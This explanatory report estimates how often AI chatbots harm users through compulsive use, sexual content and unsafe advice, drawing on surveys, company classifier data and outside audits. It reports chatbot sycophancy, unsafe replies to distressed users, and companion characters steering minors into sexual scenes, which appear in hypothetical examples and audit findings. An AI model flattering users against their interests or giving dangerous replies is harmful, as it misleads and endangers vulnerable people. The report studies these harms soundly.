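# Harms from AI chatbots in users' lives: compulsive use, sexual content and unsafe advice, and how often they occur

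## What are these harms, and how can they be counted?

An AI chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text to predict which words are likely to come next. About half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center surveys cited in JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science. Some of these people cannot control their use, some have sexual or romantic exchanges that harm them, and some get dangerous answers when in distress. Published estimates of how often these harms occur range from a fraction of one percent to more than half, and much of that variation arises because researchers counted different things.

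### The products

Companies sell two kinds of chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is meant for many tasks, from homework to computer code. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, acts as a friend, partner or fictional character. Some users treat general-purpose chatbots as companions too. In a 2025 British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds that JCOTS cites, the favourite "companion" was ChatGPT. JCOTS concluded that the distinction matters little for policy, because the risks of both kinds come from the same underlying technology. It also noted that companion chatbots more often use avatars, claim to be sentient and engage in sexualised conversation.

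Four features of chatbots matter for the rest of this report. The first is that their replies are tailored to the user. A language model generates each new reply from the words of the conversation so far, so the user's mood, beliefs and phrasing all shape it. Developers also adjust models using people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like agreement. This can lead to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this is inaccurate or against the user's interests.

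Many products also have memory, meaning they store details from earlier chats and feed them to the model when a new chat begins. This makes the exchange feel like one continuing acquaintance. A persona is a description of a character, with a name, a history and a way of speaking, that the model follows in its replies. Chatbots are available around the clock, and many products end their replies with a question or an offer that invites another message. JCOTS points out that users value some of the same qualities, including constant availability and a supportive tone.

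People confided in chatbots long before language models existed. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, mostly turned users' statements back into questions, but users still told it their troubles. Replika opened to the public in 2017 as a companionship app. Character.AI and ChatGPT followed in 2022, and ChatGPT brought the technology to a mass audience. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in August 2025, and JCOTS counted five wrongful-death suits against the company by that November. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors in 2025.

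### The harms

Compulsive use is use that a person has trouble controlling, puts before other activities, or continues despite harm. An example would be a student who deletes a companion app twice in a month, reinstalls it both times, and fails a course after chatting until four most mornings. Long hours alone do not meet the definition, since a programmer may work with a chatbot all day and stop without difficulty. Emotional reliance, a related condition, is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It can occur with or without compulsive use. For example, someone who chats for only half an hour a day may still have stopped confiding in anybody else.

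Sexual and romantic harm covers sexual or romantic exchanges with minors, and those that adults did not want or that leave them worse off. For example, it would count if a 13-year-old started an adventure story with a chatbot character, and over one evening the character's replies turned it into a romance and then a sexual scene. The same scene would not count if an adult sought it out on a product sold for that purpose, unless it left them worse off.

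An unsafe response is a reply that is likely, under a stated rubric (a marking scheme), to increase danger or to miss a sign of it. For example, a user mentions having eaten almost nothing for a week and feeling faint on the stairs, and the chatbot congratulates her on her willpower. Few graders would disagree about that reply, but many others are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians grading ChatGPT's replies to people in serious distress agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

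For all of these harms, exposure (a chatbot gave a bad reply) is easy to confuse with injury (someone ended up worse off). The woman who feels faint might show the reply to a friend who takes her to a doctor, so that she is exposed but not injured. Injury can also occur without any single bad reply. The student who fails a course may have received thousands of messages that were each pleasant and harmless, so grading replies one at a time would not detect the harm.

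### The evidence

Prevalence is the share of a defined group that has a condition or experience in a defined period. The denominator is the total used to calculate that share, which may be the number of users, messages, test prompts or hours of testing. Evidence about chatbot harms comes from four kinds of source with different denominators.

| Source | What it counts | Denominator | Typical bias |
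|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | People's own answers about their use and experiences | Respondents, who stand for a wider population if the sample is representative | Depends on wording and memory; people may hide or fail to notice a problem |
| Conversation records | Users or messages that show signs of a problem | All users or all messages in a period | False alarms and missed cases; blind to whatever people do not type |
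| Audits | Replies that graders judge unsafe | Test prompts or replies | Risky prompts push the rate up; short tests can push it down |
| Reports of harm | People who say a chatbot injured them or a relative | None | Includes only those who came forward |

Surveys can cover every product at once, as well as effects on sleep, school and friendships, which no chat log records in full. But their results depend on what exactly people are asked, as two figures for American teenagers quoted by JCOTS show. Pew found that 9% used Character.AI, while Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, found that 72% had used "AI companions" at least once. Both figures can be right, because the first covers a single product and the second a loose category. The share of teenagers with an AI companion therefore depends on the definition used. A survey taken at one moment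 also cannot show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people become heavy users.

Companies hold the conversation records and have a reliable count of their users, but their count of users affected by a harm is less reliable. No one can read billions of messages, so companies use a classifier, an automated system that sorts conversations into categories, with some errors. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate can make most of the flags wrong. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is in crisis and that a classifier is right 99% of the time, both for people in crisis and for everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 99 of the 100 people in crisis and 9,999 of the others, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures, and accepts some false alarms in order to catch more real cases.

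Counts can also be too low. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that when its filters failed to block content they should have blocked, it was usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. Someone who never mentions their distress to the chatbot will not be counted.

An audit is a planned test in which researchers pose as users, or simulate them, and grade the replies. *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes the group's 2025 audit of ChatGPT. The researchers invented three teenagers and wrote 20 prompts for each, on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, or alcohol and drugs. They sent every prompt 20 times through the API, the connection that software developers use, and graded 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. The replies show well how much ChatGPT's answers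 to the same prompt vary, but they came from only 60 different prompts, all of which CCDH chose because the subject was dangerous. An API test may also miss protections that exist only in the consumer app.

Some auditors choose the denominator more carefully. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental-health prompts before the test and decided that 201 called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Testers could then report how often ChatGPT gave one when it should have and how often it gave one unnecessarily. The 201 prompts are still not a sample of what teenagers actually type. However good the marking, an audit also measures only exposure, because a researcher takes the place of the person who might be harmed.

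Audits can also understate harm. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted answers to clear mental-health prompts in brief exchanges, but did much worse in longer conversations like those real teenagers have. A test made up of single questions would have missed most of those failures.

The remaining source is reports of harm: lawsuits, complaints, news investigations, and chat logs that users hand to researchers. The New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year, according to JCOTS. Such reports come from people who chose to come forward, so they cannot show how common an experience is. The true number could be far higher, because many people never tell anyone, and some of the reported cases might have happened without a chatbot. Percentages calculated from chat logs have the same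 problem. One 2026 study that JCOTS describes covered more than 390,000 messages, but they came from 19 people, all of whom already believed that a chatbot had seriously harmed them. Such logs do contain the actual exchanges over weeks or months, which neither a survey nor a weekly count can supply.

### Why 0.15% and 41% do not conflict

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) covered a new CCDH test of ChatGPT with simulated child users (the outlet calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm). OpenAI's figure is a share of users and the 41% is a share of responses in a test, so the roughly 270-fold gap between them doesn't show that either organisation is wrong.

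OpenAI's and CCDH's figures measure different things. OpenAI's figure is a share of all users, most of whom asked about everyday things such as recipes or spreadsheets, and it counts what people typed, regardless of how ChatGPT answered. The 0.15% therefore includes users who revealed a plan and got an excellent reply, as well as users whose crisis began long before they opened the app. CCDH's figure is a share of replies to prompts that its researchers wrote to test safeguards on subjects such as self-harm. It measures how ChatGPT handled those prompts, not how many children send similar ones.

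The number most readers want is the share of users who get an unsafe response in a given week, which is the product of two others:

share of users who send a risky message × share of those users who get at least one unsafe response

OpenAI's 0.15% is a rough estimate of the first term for one kind of risk. CCDH's 41% can't serve as the second term, so the product of the two figures, about 0.06%, is worthless. CCDH's prompts came from researchers posing as children, while OpenAI counted users of all ages. The 41% is also a share of replies, and a person who sends thirty risky messages has many more chances of getting a bad answer than a person who sends one. The two figures are also thirteen months apart, and OpenAI changed its models in that time.

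OpenAI publishes both kinds of number. In the same post as the 0.15%, it reported that its newest model fell short on about 9% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It had deliberately chosen difficult cases, and cautioned that such error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

The share of users affected also depends on the period counted. If 0.15% of users show these signs in any given week, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week and the user base stays the same.

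### Showing cause

Even a perfect count of these harms would not show whether chatbots caused them. Lawyers and epidemiologists distinguish between general causation, which is whether a product or feature can cause a kind of harm or raises its rate, and specific causation, which is whether it caused the harm in a particular case.

The best evidence for general causation comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, because the groups then differ only by chance in everything else. Such experiments can measure mood or loneliness over a few weeks. They cannot ethically or practically be run on suicide, so for the gravest outcomes researchers have to compare people who made their own choices about using chatbots and who differ in many other ways. JCOTS found little evidence so far of population-wide causal links between design features and emotional harm,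 and attributed this to the technology's newness and the many other influences on a person's life. The products also keep changing, so a finding about a 2024 chatbot may not hold for its successor. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for AI risks in general, with evidence coming slowly while the systems improve fast.

Proof that a chatbot feature causes harm in general would not show that it harmed a particular person. If a feature raised the yearly rate of one kind of breakdown from 10 to 15 in every 100,000 users, ten of those 15 breakdowns would have happened anyway. From the rates alone, there would be a one-in-three chance that the feature caused any given breakdown. To say more about one person's case, an investigator would need their chat logs, their medical history and an account of what else was happening in their life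 at the time.

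## How many people turn to chatbots for company or in distress?

By late 2025, about one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and about one in twelve did so at least monthly. Other surveys of young people give figures from under 3% to nearly 60%, depending on the question. Figures for adults are less certain. All these figures measure use rather than harm, and many users say the chatbot helped them.

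### Young people who ask for advice

The best estimates come from two surveys by RAND, an American research institute. RAND used panels recruited from random samples of US households, so the results can represent English-speaking young people across the country. For *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025. They asked whether respondents had ever sought "advice or help" from generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) when feeling sad, angry or nervous. Of the respondents, 13.1% said yes, which corresponds to about 5.4 million young people.

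McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed another 1,009 people in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* and found that the share had risen to 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people. The earlier survey took place only about nine months before, though they date it to 2024.

Changes in RAND's method may explain part of the rise. In early 2025 RAND asked about "generative AI" and gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Snapchat's My AI as examples. In November it asked about "AI chatbots" and added Character.AI and Meta AI as examples, which may have reminded some respondents of conversations they would otherwise have left out. RAND also drew the early sample from two panels and the later one from a single panel. Still, the rise of six percentage points is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size.

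Most of the growth was among minors. The published totals imply that the rate doubled among 12- to 17-year-olds, from about 8% to about 16%, but rose only from 22% to 24% among 18- to 21-year-olds. The early survey included just 147 people in the older group, so this comparison is rough.

The growth was also almost entirely in occasional use. The share of all young people who sought advice from AI at least monthly barely changed, from 8.6% in early 2025 to 8.2% in November, while many more had tried it. Among those who had sought advice from AI, the share doing so at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. In November, 5.8% of users sought advice daily or almost daily, or about 1% of the whole age group. That last figure depends on the answers of roughly ten respondents.

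In the November survey, 63.3% of users had told nobody about this use, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Parents and clinicians therefore can't reliably report how often young people use chatbots this way. McBain and colleagues did not ask which chatbots respondents used or what happened in the conversations.

A separate survey by the Pew Research Center found a similar figure for American teenagers, with 12% using chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% using them for casual conversation (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*).

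### Children from age 9

In March 2026, the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media (2026), reaching them through parents on a randomly recruited panel. The margin of error was 3.8 percentage points for the full sample and larger for any one age group. The survey found that 86% of the children had used AI in some form and 24% used it every day. These figures include the AI summaries that appear above search results, which many children see without looking for them. Chatbot use was lower, at 67% overall and 58% among 9- to 12-year-olds.

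Among the children who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 32% of all children in the age range, well above RAND's 19.2%, even though RAND's respondents were older. The figure is probably higher because "personal problems" covers much more than distress. One child told the researchers that people their age used AI for "advice on friends or dating or whatever". Frequent use was again less common, with 13% of AI users discussing feelings or problems at least weekly.

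When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% chose a chatbot, as did 16% of those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10.

A later survey of 1,211 children by the same organisation gave a lower figure for the youngest group. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published in October, reports that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one, compared with 58% in March. The October question covered companions as well as chatbots, which should have raised the figure. It was probably lower because Common Sense Media (2026) designed the October survey to find out how children spend their free time, so a child who had used a chatbot only for schoolwork might well have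 answered no. In March, 47% of the AI users aged 9 to 12 had used AI on a school device. The two surveys are much closer for teenagers, and some of the gap for younger children may be chance.

The October results also suggest that most children do not especially enjoy chatbots. In the survey, 11% of teenage users and 15% of younger users said they enjoyed AI "a lot". The gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other screen medium in the survey.

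### Why other surveys disagree

The highest figure for distress comes from the Jed Foundation, an American charity that works to prevent suicide among young people. It surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. Nearly three in five said they had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, nearly a third had used it for advice on relationships or solving problems, and more than one in ten talked to it for companionship (Jed Foundation, 2026). The students were not a random national sample, because they came from 21 schools and school districts enrolled in the foundation's own programmes. Schools that join a mental health programme may differ from those that do not.

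The wording of a survey question affects these figures at least as much as the sample does. Using AI while stressed is different from asking it for help with stress. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 17-year-old who has a chatbot help her put her tasks in order when they overwhelm her. She could truthfully say that she uses AI when overwhelmed, but few people would call this mental health support. In the same article, a 15-year-old says he repeatedly asked ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether he would be OK, which is closer to seeking comfort. The Jed Foundation's figure probably includes both kinds of use.

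*General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.7% of 24,132 secondary school and college students in England, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, had used AI for mental health support in the past year. The students answered between February and May 2025, around the time RAND found a rate of 13.1% in the United States. This sample was not random either, and the countries and time periods differ, but Okechukwu and colleagues point to their narrower question as a possible reason for the lower figure. They asked students where they had gone for mental health support and listed AI among options that ranged from websites to specialist services. Many other surveys ask how people use AI and list mental health as one of the uses. A student who had complained to ChatGPT about a bad day might not think of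 that as mental health support.

Surgo Health, a health data company, surveyed a nationally representative sample of more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 12% of those with mental health struggles had used generative AI for support. In *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care*, MacPhee and Sgaier, who head the Jed Foundation and Surgo Health, write as though the 12% applied to everyone surveyed. But Education Week (2026) also describes this part of the research as covering a smaller group who reported struggles. If so, Surgo's more detailed findings about those who used AI for support come from fewer than about 160 people.

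| Source | Group | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | English students, early 2025 | Used AI for mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
| The Jed Foundation, with Surgo Health | Americans aged 13–24 with mental health struggles | Used generative AI for mental health support | 12% |
| Silberling, reporting Pew | American teenagers | Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
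| McBain and colleagues | Americans aged 12–21, November 2025 | Ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | Americans aged 9–17, March 2026 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | About 32% |
| The Jed Foundation | Students in its partner schools, 2025–26 | Used AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |

RAND's figure is the most useful of these for estimating how many young Americans seek help from chatbots, because RAND surveyed a random sample and asked about seeking advice in distress. The figure includes anyone who has *ever* done so, so 8% is the better estimate of how many do it regularly.

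### The 72% who have used "companions"

It is harder to count people who use chatbots for company than people who use them for advice. The finding that 72% of American teenagers had ever used an AI companion comes from a 2025 survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, which Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* announced that July. According to The Yeshiva World's *Study Finds Over 70% of Teens Use AI Companions*, the researchers defined companions as platforms designed to serve as "digital friends", but added that young people were using ChatGPT and Claude in the same way. A teenager who had once chatted with ChatGPT for fun could therefore reasonably have answered yes.

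Among teenagers, 52% use AI companions at least a few times a month and 13% use them daily, according to *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* from CSBA, an association of California school boards. Their reasons were often casual. In the summary by Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, 30% cited entertainment, 28% curiosity and 18% advice, while 9% said that a companion was easier to talk to than real people.

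So 72% is a fair estimate of how many teenagers have tried something they would call a companion, but a poor estimate of how many depend on one for company. That share could be higher than the 13% who use companions daily, if some teenagers who depend on one don't use it every day, or lower, because some daily users are there for the games and stories. The Jed Foundation found that a similar share of students, more than one in ten, talk to AI for companionship, though its sample was less representative.

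### Adults

Evidence about adults is weaker. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, states that robust population data on this use do not yet exist. The estimates it cites include 24% of American adults, from a preliminary survey, and 37% of British adults. A survey in ten countries found that 54% of consumers had used AI for emotional or mental wellbeing, a much broader category.

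*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that 24% and 35% of adults in two American samples of about 1,800 each used chatbots for such support. Rates were higher among people with a past or present mental health condition, at 49% of 499 Americans and 38% of 771 Dutch adults. The paper also cites a review of earlier research in which estimates ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users, and the reviewers settled on about 27%.

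Even the lower American figure, 24%, may be too high for adults as a whole, because RAND found the same rate among 18- to 21-year-olds, and young people took up chatbots faster than anyone else. People in their sixties probably ask chatbots for mental health advice less often than university students do. Students report high rates, and Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) describes a University of Bath study in which those with the lowest wellbeing were the most likely to rely on the tools.

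### Whether it helps, and what else is available

In RAND's surveys, 92.7% of users in early 2025 and 91.7% in November found the advice somewhat or very helpful. But only 25.0% of the November group called it very helpful, and the scale had no neutral answer, so people with mild or mixed feelings would naturally have chosen "somewhat helpful". Okechukwu and colleagues included a neutral answer, and 31.4% of the English users chose it, while 55.9% called the support helpful and 12.8% called it unhelpful. Surgo's respondents, all of whom had been struggling, were less positive. MacPhee and Sgaier report that half felt neutral or negative about the support and that one in three wished they had not used it.

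Users' satisfaction also doesn't reliably show whether the advice was good. McBain and colleagues caution that users may rate a chatbot as helpful because it flatters them. Some of Surgo's respondents said that the chatbot was telling them what they wanted to hear. One felt a little better afterwards, but compared it to "putting a band-aid on a giant gash".

The strongest argument for these tools is that some people have nobody else to turn to. McBain and colleagues note that 40% of American adolescents with a recent major depressive episode received no mental health care. In Surgo's survey, 65% of those who used AI for support said they did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know that professional help was possible, were two to three times as likely to have used AI for support.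 Cost and transport were also common obstacles. In MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, Hannah Kemp of Surgo Health said that opening ChatGPT is much easier than working out what insurance covers or raising the subject of therapy with parents. For someone in this position, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all, so even a mediocre conversation could be an improvement.

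Estimates differ on how many users rely on AI as their only support. About a third of the users Surgo studied did, and they were more likely than those who also had professional support to report neutral or negative experiences. In England, 52 of 662 users had used AI alone. The other 92.1% had also found support elsewhere, nearly half of them from formal services. RAND found that young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely than others to ask a chatbot (27.7% did). Most users therefore seem to use chatbots alongside other help, but 63.2% of the users in England still wanted more support than they had.

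A chatbot can also help by directing people to care. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 39% of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said a chatbot had told them where to get mental health support. Among those who were lonely at least some of the time, 48% said so.

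## What do companies' own conversation records show?

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 imply that about 1.2 million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300. Both figures come from classifiers that detect distress or risk in what people type, so neither measures how many people a chatbot harmed.

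### OpenAI's three estimates

OpenAI looked for signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (abnormally high energy, often with little sleep), suicidal planning or intent, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People a week, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (wider definition) |
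| Possible emotional reliance | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the total of 800 million earlier that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

The message shares show how little evidence a classifier has. Dividing the message share for emotional reliance by the user share gives one fifth, so a user with signs of reliance sends, on average, one message showing them for every five messages of any kind that an average user sends. If the average user sent 25 messages a week (an invented figure), a user with signs of reliance would send about five that showed them. This calculation does not work for suicide because OpenAI defined the two shares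 differently. The user share covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

The estimate for emotional reliance comes closest of the three to measuring an effect of the product, because nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it. But some of these users may have withdrawn from other people before they started using it.

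### Are these rates unusually high?

In recent years, about 5% of American adults have seriously considered suicide each year and roughly 1.5% have made a plan, according to the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is lower, but it covers one week rather than a year.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 1.5% of ChatGPT's users show signs of planning at some point in a year and that the weekly share stays at 0.15%. Those users would then show signs in about five different weeks each, on average (0.15% × 52 ÷ 1.5%), which is plausible for a crisis that lasts a month or keeps returning. If different people were flagged every week, the yearly share would be 7.8%, about five times the American rate for making a plan. Many of the same people are therefore probably counted repeatedly, unless a lot of the flags are wrong.

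The comparison can't show whether ChatGPT's users are at higher or lower risk than other people. The users live all over the world and have a different mix of ages from American adults, and an unknown number of people with suicidal plans never mention them to a chatbot. The measures also differ, because survey respondents report whether they made a plan, while a classifier flags conversations that seem to contain signs of one.

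### How errors distort a rare count

Suppose that 1,000 of a million users are at risk. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, so it flags 900 people who are at risk and 999 who are not. The apparent rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate of 0.1%, and fewer than half of the flags are correct.

A company that knows how often its classifier makes each kind of error can correct for them:

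true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of people at risk whom the classifier correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. Subtracting the false-positive rate in the numerator removes the flags that would appear even if nobody were at risk. The division then corrects for the people at risk whom the classifier missed. In the example, (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) gives the true rate of 0.1%.

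OpenAI did not publish either error rate with its estimates, or say whether it had corrected the estimates for these errors. Uncorrected errors could change the results substantially. If its classifier had the error rates in the example, an observed 0.15% would mean a true rate of about 0.06%, or 445,000 people a week instead of 1.2 million. If the classifier instead caught only 60% of real cases and wrongly flagged just 0.01% of other users, the true figure would be about 1.9 million. Both pairs of error rates are hypothetical, but OpenAI has published nothing that rules out either pair.

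Clinicians could narrow the range by reading a sample of flagged conversations to see how many flags are correct. In the example, they would find that 47% are, or about 900 of the 1,899. Estimating how many cases the classifier missed is much harder, because in the example only 100 of the roughly 998,000 users without a flag are at risk. Reviewers would have to read an enormous number of ordinary conversations to find enough missed cases.

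### How much did ChatGPT's replies improve?

OpenAI published its estimates alongside an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. It estimated that, compared with the August 15, 2025 version of GPT-5, the update reduced replies in real use that fell short of the company's guidelines. The estimated reductions in difficult conversations were 65% for psychosis, mania and similar problems, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance.

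OpenAI did not publish the starting rates for these falls. A 65% fall could mean that the share of poor replies went from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning received one relevant reply a week, 84,000 of them would get a poor one each week at the 7% rate, and 4,200 at the 0.35% rate.

OpenAI published scores from tests it had deliberately made difficult. For each subject, an automated grader marked replies in more than 1,000 conversations against OpenAI's guidelines. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o.

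| Subject | August GPT-5: replies that met the guidelines | Updated GPT-5 | Clinicians' finding: fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 27% | 92% | 39% (677 replies) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% (630 replies) |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% (507 replies) |

News reports sometimes present these scores as failure rates in everyday use. ChatGPT's failure rate on the hard test for suicide and self-harm was 9%, but ABC7 News wrote that, by OpenAI's own admission, ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time.

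The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated grader. On the psychosis test, the model's failure rate as scored by the grader fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of about 89%, while the clinicians found a reduction of 39%. The two comparisons used different older models, which may explain some of the gap. The grader may also have been more lenient than the clinicians, or OpenAI may have trained the model on the same guidelines that the grader applied.

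The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called "fair". Two people judging at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved half the replies, and 68% of the time if each approved 80% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). So if most of the replies were acceptable, 71% is barely better than chance. A score of 91% therefore shows how closely ChatGPT followed OpenAI's guidelines, and a competent clinician might judge many of the individual replies differently.

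### What OpenAI has added since

OpenAI issued two updates on its mental health work in the first half of 2026, but neither included new estimates of how many users are in distress. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, put the company's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the October share still held, about 1.35 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning, but that share may have changed as ChatGPT gained users.

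The May update, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. OpenAI stores them for a limited time and restricts them to serious safety concerns. In tests where the danger became clear gradually over one long conversation, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Where the signs were spread over several conversations, the gains were 39% and 52%, respectively.

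OpenAI again gave no starting scores, but if the share of safe replies rose by half, it was at most 67% before the change, because it can't exceed 100%. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Both results can be true, because the company wrote new tests for risks that build up slowly, and a model's score depends heavily on how hard the test is.

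In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average can be low even if some teenagers use it very heavily. If 2% spent four hours a day on ChatGPT and everyone else spent ten minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

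OpenAI also found that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped or paused within five minutes, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). The company offered this as evidence that its measures work. However, some of these teenagers were about to stop anyway, and finding out how many would require a comparison with similar users who saw no reminder. Outside testers also disagree sharply with OpenAI's account of its safeguards. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published the same day, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

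### Emotional conversations with Claude

Anthropic has published two large studies of conversations on Claude.ai, its service for adults. Both relied on Clio, a tool that uses language models to group and summarise conversations, so researchers see descriptions of the groups rather than individual chats.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations. It excluded writing tasks such as stories and blog posts, then kept conversations in which people had an emotional or psychological reason for talking to Claude, such as wanting company, counselling or relationship advice. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage such role-play, so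 the rates on companion chatbots could be very different.

The 2.9% is a share of conversations, and the share of people could be much higher. If every user had 34 conversations with Claude in a week, 33 about work and one about a divorce, only 2.9% of conversations would be emotional, even though every user had turned to Claude for support.

Claude pushed back on users in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, often for safety reasons, such as when a user asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. Anthropic also found that users' last three messages were slightly more positive in tone than their first three, but cautioned that people may describe a problem at the start and discuss it in more neutral language later. The researchers did not follow individuals over time or examine extreme use or the reinforcement of delusions. The study therefore describes typical emotional use of Claude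 and provides little evidence about the rarer cases in which serious harm is most likely.

### Conversations that may distort beliefs and choices

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) directly examined delusions and dependence in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for three ways a chatbot might undermine a person's judgement: leaving the user with false beliefs (reality distortion), replacing the user's moral judgements with its own (value judgment distortion), and leading the user to act against their own values (action distortion).

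A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, would count as severe reality distortion. Opus also rated circumstances that might make distortion more likely, including the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude and dependence on it.

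| What Claude Opus 4.5 rated | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for reality distortion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for value judgment distortion | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for action distortion | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Emotional attachment to Claude | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence on Claude | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability of the user | 1 in 55 | About 1 in 300 |

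These figures are shares of conversations, while OpenAI's are shares of users or messages, so a direct comparison can't show whether dependence is more common with one product than the other.

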